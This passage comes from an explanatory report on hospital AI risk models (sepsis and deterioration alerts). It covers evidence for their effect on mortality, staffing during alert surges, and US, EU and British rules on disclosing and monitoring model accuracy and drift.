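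RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey took this approach with the Epic Deterioration Index. Becker's Hospital Review reports that its flagship hospital began validating the index in February 2023. The hospital adjusted the index because it was too sensitive, and set the highest alert level at a score of 60. It chose to notify the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or the attending doctor. RWJBarnabas later extended the program to ten more hospitals.

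Nahass and colleagues published the results in NEJM AI in 2026. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the study covered 23,132 high-risk patients. Hospital mortality fell from 23.1% before the program to 18.6% afterward. The response team was called in 25.3% of stays before the program and 37.5% afterward, but transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower.

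The unadjusted figures show a 24% reduction in the odds of death, so adjusting for differences between patients removed about a quarter of the apparent improvement. Given the original death rate, an 18% reduction in the odds corresponds to roughly 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients. Stays with a team call rose by 122 per 1,000. If these extra calls explained the whole benefit, each would have had a 27% chance, on average, of saving a life, but only 23% of high-risk patients had originally been dying.

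Some of the benefit must therefore have come from elsewhere. The team may have reached other patients sooner, and the researchers also credit staff training and greater awareness. Rutgers Health quotes a senior author saying the benefit "was not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm".

A comparison of patients before and after a program can also reflect unrelated improvements. RWJBarnabas was finishing the installation of a new health record system during this period, according to Becker's. If nurses began to record vital signs and other observations more completely, less severely ill patients might have reached a score of 60 and lowered the death rate in that group. The Stanford comparison by Gallo and colleagues, which avoided much of this problem, found no clear difference in deaths.

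The New Jersey system also left more to human judgment than its description suggests. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes alerts that automatically activated the rapid response team, but more than 60% of high-risk stays still had no team activation after the program began. The program seems to have removed the need for a bedside nurse to call, while the team still decided how to respond.

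Other hospitals have tried similar designs. *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* (2021) found faster responses and lower mortality after a hospital began calling its emergency team automatically for patients who scored high on a simple scale. This was also a before-and-after study, and part of its result covers only patients the team treated. If automatic calls bring in less severely ill patients, mortality in that group falls even if nobody's care improves. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) described a system in which nurses working remotely reviewed the records of high-risk patients before contacting the response team.

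### What automatic calls would need in a sudden shift

A response team can't grow as fast as the number of alerts. In Michigan's first wave, 14% of COVID-19 stays reached a deterioration score of 68.8. In Stanford's validation, only about 2.4% of stays reached 65. If a third of a hospital's patients had COVID-19 and crossed the threshold at Michigan's rate, the total share would be

(2/3 × 2.4%) + (1/3 × 14%) = 6.3%

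That is about 2.6 times the usual number. A team that normally receives eight notifications in a 12-hour shift, and spends 40 minutes on each, would receive 21 and need 14 hours to handle them. The comparison between the two hospitals is rough, but it shows that automatic calls could quickly take up all of a team's time.

The hospital would need to decide in advance who may raise the threshold or switch off the automatic calls, and how many notifications would justify it. A remote nurse like those in Escobar's study could sort the notifications first, though the nurse could also be overwhelmed. The team examines patients soon after an alert, so it could record whether each visit was needed. This would give the hospital a rough estimate of the alerts' usefulness within days, well before it had complete data on deaths or transfers.

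Bedside nurses must still be able to call the team themselves, and the team must keep time for those calls. About six in ten of the Michigan COVID-19 patients who deteriorated never reached the high-risk threshold. If nurses come to assume that the system will flag anyone in danger, they may call less often for the patients it misses. A hospital could watch for this by counting nurses' calls made without an alert and having the team examine a few randomly chosen patients with low scores each week.

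## What regulators and hospitals now require

As of December 2026, no US federal rule requires hospitals to check whether their risk models are still accurate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers some of the models in these cases to be medical devices, which it regulates, but many similar tools have gone into use without its review. A separate rule that requires suppliers to disclose how they built and tested their models ends on December 28. In the European Union, new duties on monitoring and human oversight will not apply to AI medical devices until August 2028. Hospitals therefore do most of the checking themselves, and poorer hospitals tend to do less of it.

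### Which models are medical devices in the US

The maker of a medical device often needs the FDA's permission to sell it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which programs escape this requirement under a law that Congress passed in December 2016. Software that helps clinicians make decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment that measures the body.
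2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
3. It supports a clinician's judgment without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the clinician review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

Sepsis alerts fail this test. The guidance lists as devices software that analyzes a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts a clinician. It also lists software that looks for signs of deterioration in hourly pulse and oxygen readings from the health record. These examples closely match Epic's sepsis model and its Deterioration Index. The FDA reasons that a clinician facing an urgent decision has no time to review how the software reached its answer, and that automation bias gets worse under time pressure.

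The FDA is more lenient toward predictions about the more distant future. If software offers only one recommendation because only one is medically appropriate, and it meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. One example is a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. A program that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to prompt immediate action, would still need the FDA's permission. The guidance makes the same distinction between predicting a patient's future risk of heart disease and predicting a cardiac event in the next 24 hours.

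The table compares the models in these cases with the closest examples in the guidance. The last column is an interpretation, not an official ruling.

| Model | Closest FDA example | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model, COMPOSER | Alert for sepsis or stroke | Device |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Alert based on hourly pulse and oxygen readings | Device |
| Penn cancer mortality model | Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Rules not enforced, if clinicians can review the basis |
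| VA risk score | Falls between the transplant example and a program that predicts hospitalization for heart failure, which is a device | Unclear |
| Michigan infection model | None | Unclear |

Penn's model might still fail the fourth condition. The FDA recommends that software warn clinicians about missing or unexpected inputs, and missing blood tests were a likely cause of Penn's problem. But a warning attached to the model's output would not have helped much, because clinicians saw only the patients on the weekly list, and untested patients almost never reached it. A useful warning would have had to cover patients the model had not flagged.

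The distinction between urgent and long-range predictions is a reasonable guide to how quickly an error could hurt someone, but not to how quickly anyone would notice it. Michigan's nurses complained about sepsis alerts within weeks, whereas Penn's clinicians had no obvious sign that prompts were missing. The FDA is therefore most lenient toward long-range models, whose failures are easy to overlook.

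The FDA's 2026 guidance changed less than the agency suggested. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the guidance would "cut unnecessary regulation", but the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concluded that it was not a fundamental shift. According to the National Law Review, the FDA removed most of the language under which software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third condition. This makes little difference to sepsis alerts, because software for urgent decisions still fails the fourth.

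### What device rules would have changed in April 2020

The 2016 law was in force when COVID-19 arrived, as the FDA page on the guidance confirms. But the agency did not finalize its first guidance on the law until 2022, and FDA guidance is not binding. MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026) notes that many sepsis tools have operated as general decision support without FDA review.

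If the FDA had applied its current interpretation before the pandemic, Epic would have needed permission to sell both of its models. This would probably have mattered most for the Deterioration Index, which hospitals used for three years before anyone published a peer-reviewed test. The FDA could have asked for evidence before hospitals began using it.

FDA review would not have prevented the surge in sepsis alerts, because it would have relied on data from earlier patients, which could not have shown how the model would behave on wards full of COVID-19 patients. Device makers also have to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, but it is not clear that a surge in alerts or a missing prompt would have counted as any of these.

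Device rules can also slow repairs, because a maker may need new permission before it significantly changes a device. To reduce this delay, the FDA can approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. In the plan, the maker describes which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. It can then make those changes without applying again. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, so they were not an established option in April 2020.

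This kind of plan suits changes that a maker can foresee. It could allow recalibration whenever predicted and observed death rates differ by more than a set amount, which is roughly what Northwell's self-updating calculator did. A plan for a disease that changes what a fever indicates would be harder to write, because nobody would know in advance which inputs the model needed or how long the changes would last. A plan could also make the model worse if it allowed automatic retraining on data from a few abnormal months.

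### The Bayesian Health clearance

On April 30, 2026, the FDA cleared a sepsis monitor made by Bayesian Health, a New York company. Bayesian Health (2026) describes it as the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive clearance. The FDA had authorized another AI sepsis tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, in 2024, so the claim applies only to continuous monitors.

The product went through the 510(k) process, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), the agency's database entry for the monitor, shows that the company applied on March 6, 2025, almost 14 months before the decision. Because the FDA did not authorize a change control plan, Bayesian Health might need another clearance before supplying a substantially retrained version if a new disease made the monitor unreliable. That review might be quicker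 than the first, but a 14-month review starting in April 2020 would have lasted until June 2021.

The database entry lists no conditions for monitoring the product's accuracy in hospitals and no threshold at which the company would have to warn hospitals or withdraw the alerts. Requirements for all devices of the same type may still apply to the product.

Company officials told CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's news service, that no other cleared AI device detects sepsis before clinicians suspect it (*FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*). Epic's original model did no better than chance at this task in Michigan. Medical Device Network reports that the company's monitor detected sepsis early with a sensitivity of 82% in a prospective study, and that patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when doctors responded promptly to its alerts.

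The second figure is weaker evidence than it may appear. It compares patients whose doctors responded promptly with patients whose doctors did not, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. It also doesn't show how either group would have fared without the monitor.

The FDA is still considering how to oversee such products after clearance. In September 2025, it asked for public comments on how to measure how well AI devices perform in everyday use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. The request created no new duties for companies or hospitals.

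### A disclosure rule that is about to end

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification program for health record software. Certification is voluntary for suppliers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. According to a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2025), 96% of hospitals had a certified record system in 2021.

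Since January 2025, suppliers of certified software have had to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they offer. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main ones: who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed in testing, and plans for maintaining and monitoring it. Suppliers also have to manage the tool's risks. The rule does not require hospitals to disclose these facts about models they built for themselves, such as Penn's.

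In April 2020, hospitals were entitled to much less information. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the older requirements for decision support as a citation, the developer's name, the funding source, and the release and revision dates. If the current, fuller list had applied, Michigan might have learned, more than a year before its own evaluation came out, how Epic defined sepsis and which patients it had used to test the model. The current list also includes unsuitable uses, which would have given hospitals a reason to ask whether the Deterioration Index was ready for COVID-19 patients. But developers writing a disclosure in 2019 could not have foreseen that the share of patients with sepsis alerts would more than double.

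ONC has decided to withdraw these requirements. The new rule, HTI-5, takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to the GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress from its audit office. Suppliers will no longer have to disclose the 31 facts or follow the risk management rules. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) notes that the rule also ends federal certification audits of how suppliers monitor drift.

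ONC argues that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. ONC also says in the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that lower barriers will bring more competitors into the market and give hospitals more choice.

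The first argument is true, but it overlooks the committee that decides whether to install a model. That committee needs to know the dates of the model's training data, even if a nurse on a night shift doesn't. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the withdrawal, and that some commenters said the main readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software.

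The savings are also easy to misread. ONC expects to save suppliers $108.1 million a year, which it converts into a single present value by assuming that the savings continue forever and discounting them at 7%:

$108.1 million / 0.07 = about $1.54 billion

This is close to the published $1.55 billion. The estimate covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revises seven more, so it does not show how much the AI disclosures cost.

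Relying on the FDA leaves a gap because a supplier could sell a long-range mortality model like Penn's that the FDA treats leniently. After December 28, the federal certification program would not require the supplier to disclose how the model worked. The antidiscrimination rule would still require hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Those efforts might reveal a model that works worse for one group, but not one that has started to miss patients in every group equally.

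### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an independent safety assessment. This category includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Suppliers must also collect and analyze data on each system's performance for as long as it is in use.

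A hospital using such a system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, follow the supplier's instructions, and monitor how the system works. If the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend use.

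These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, including triage of emergency patients. The date is August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by existing EU safety laws, including medical devices. Most hospital risk models would fall under the later date. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties would not apply to them directly.

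None of these requirements existed in April 2020. The EU had planned to introduce stricter medical device rules that May but postponed them by a year so that companies and authorities could concentrate on the pandemic.

The AI Act's duties would have suited some of the American cases. A hospital in Michigan's position would have had to tell Epic about any risk it found, which could have helped the company warn other hospitals. The duty to check input data would have been relevant at Penn, where the share of visits without recent blood tests was rising. But the Act sets no numerical limit on drift, so a hospital would still have had to decide how large a change was too large. The Act also calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the experiments with biased models suggest awareness alone may not protect them from it.

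Since June 2025, manufacturers selling medical devices in Great Britain have had to monitor them more systematically in use and report serious incidents sooner. These rules cover software that counts as a medical device, but they place the main duty on the manufacturer rather than the hospital.

### What hospitals check and who pays

Few binding rules exist, so American hospitals decide for themselves how closely to monitor their models. In the 2024 national survey, most hospitals with predictive models said they had checked at least some of them after installation. In a 2025 *Health Affairs* analysis of the 2023 survey, Paige Nong and colleagues found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to run such tests if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health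 system or built their own models.

These figures probably overstate how well hospitals could detect a sudden failure. A hospital that tested a model once, before putting it into use, could truthfully say it had evaluated the model for accuracy. The surveys also do not measure how often hospitals repeat the tests or what they do when a model performs badly.

The most detailed national advice comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. In September 2025, they recommended that hospitals formally oversee AI, test tools for risk and bias, monitor them after launch, train staff, and report safety problems confidentially so that others can learn from them. Hospitals could ignore this voluntary guidance without losing their accreditation. If it had existed in April 2020, it would have supported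 what Michigan's committee did, but it would not have required other hospitals to have such a committee.

None of these measures funds monitoring, so hospitals pay for it unless their contracts require suppliers to share the cost. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 disclosures into their purchase agreements and to ask for them again whenever the supplier updates a model. It also recommends recording the alerts staff override, the outputs they reverse and the time each review takes.

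A contract can require more than the expiring federal rule does. For example, it could require the supplier to tell all its customers when one of them pauses a model, and to give the hospital access to the score and inputs behind each alert. The federal rule gave large and small hospitals the same information, but a hospital with hundreds of beds may be able to negotiate these extra terms, while a small rural hospital has much less bargaining power.

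### The dispute over mandatory monitoring

People who want stronger rules argue that the government is retreating just as hospitals are using more AI. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) points out that the disclosure requirements were the first federal transparency rules for predictive AI in certified health records. In a letter to ONC about the plan to withdraw these requirements, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label.

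Nonalgorithmic describes government checks on a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six AI suppliers over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians then approved about 58% of the rest, bringing the total to 84%. The 58% is not an error rate, because the AI may be right to refer doubtful cases to a person. Checking this requires records of both the AI's and the clinicians' decisions.

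Suppliers generally prefer fewer requirements. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health record software, was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations and said the changes would help both developers and the hospitals that use their products. It did not single out the AI disclosures. The broader argument against mandatory monitoring is that compliance takes time away from improving tools, and that a hospital might switch off a useful model because it can't afford the audits.

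The concern about small hospitals has a statistical basis as well as a financial one. Suppose a rule required each hospital to estimate the sensitivity of its sepsis model to within 10 percentage points. If the true sensitivity were 33%, as in the first Michigan evaluation, the number of sepsis cases needed would be about

1.96² × 0.33 × 0.67 / 0.10² = 85

Michigan had about 240 cases a month in that evaluation, so it could collect 85 in less than two weeks. A hospital with five cases a month would need 17 months, and the crisis that changed the model's performance might be over by then. Hiring an auditor would not help, because the auditor would have the same few cases.

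A legal limit on drift would also have to specify a measure, and the pandemic cases show why the choice matters. A limit based on AUROC would not have flagged the Massachusetts COVID-19 model, whose AUROC barely changed while its PPV fell by more than half. A limit based on PPV would have penalized the VA's score mainly because hospitalization or death became less common. A rule requiring retraining whenever a model crossed the limit could also force hospitals to retrain on unrepresentative data.

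Suppliers can collect enough cases to estimate a model's sensitivity more easily than small hospitals can. One hundred hospitals with five sepsis cases each a month would together have 500 a month, so a supplier could estimate sensitivity to within 10 percentage points after about five days. The supplier could also spot a surge of alerts at several hospitals before any one of them was sure something had changed. Pooled results can hide local failures, though, as the wide range of results for the original Epic sepsis model shows, so each hospital would still need to track simple figures that don't require outcome data, such as the share of patients flagged and the share of inputs missing.

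Under a reasonable division of duties, suppliers would have to measure accuracy across their customers and publish the results, and hospitals would have to track their own alerts and inputs and report unusual changes. This would cost small hospitals much less than a full audit. It would require sharing some patient data, and suppliers might resist publishing unfavorable results, so it would probably need a legal requirement or pressure from large customers.

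Models that hospitals build themselves do not fit this arrangement, because the same institution is both supplier and user. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed that Congress create separate rules for AI that academic medical centers develop and use. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he argues that these models should be regulated, but not under the same rules as commercial devices, and three experts the publication interviewed supported the plan. Such rules could cover Penn's mortality model, Michigan's infection model and COMPOSER, none of which has an outside supplier that could compare its performance across many hospitals.
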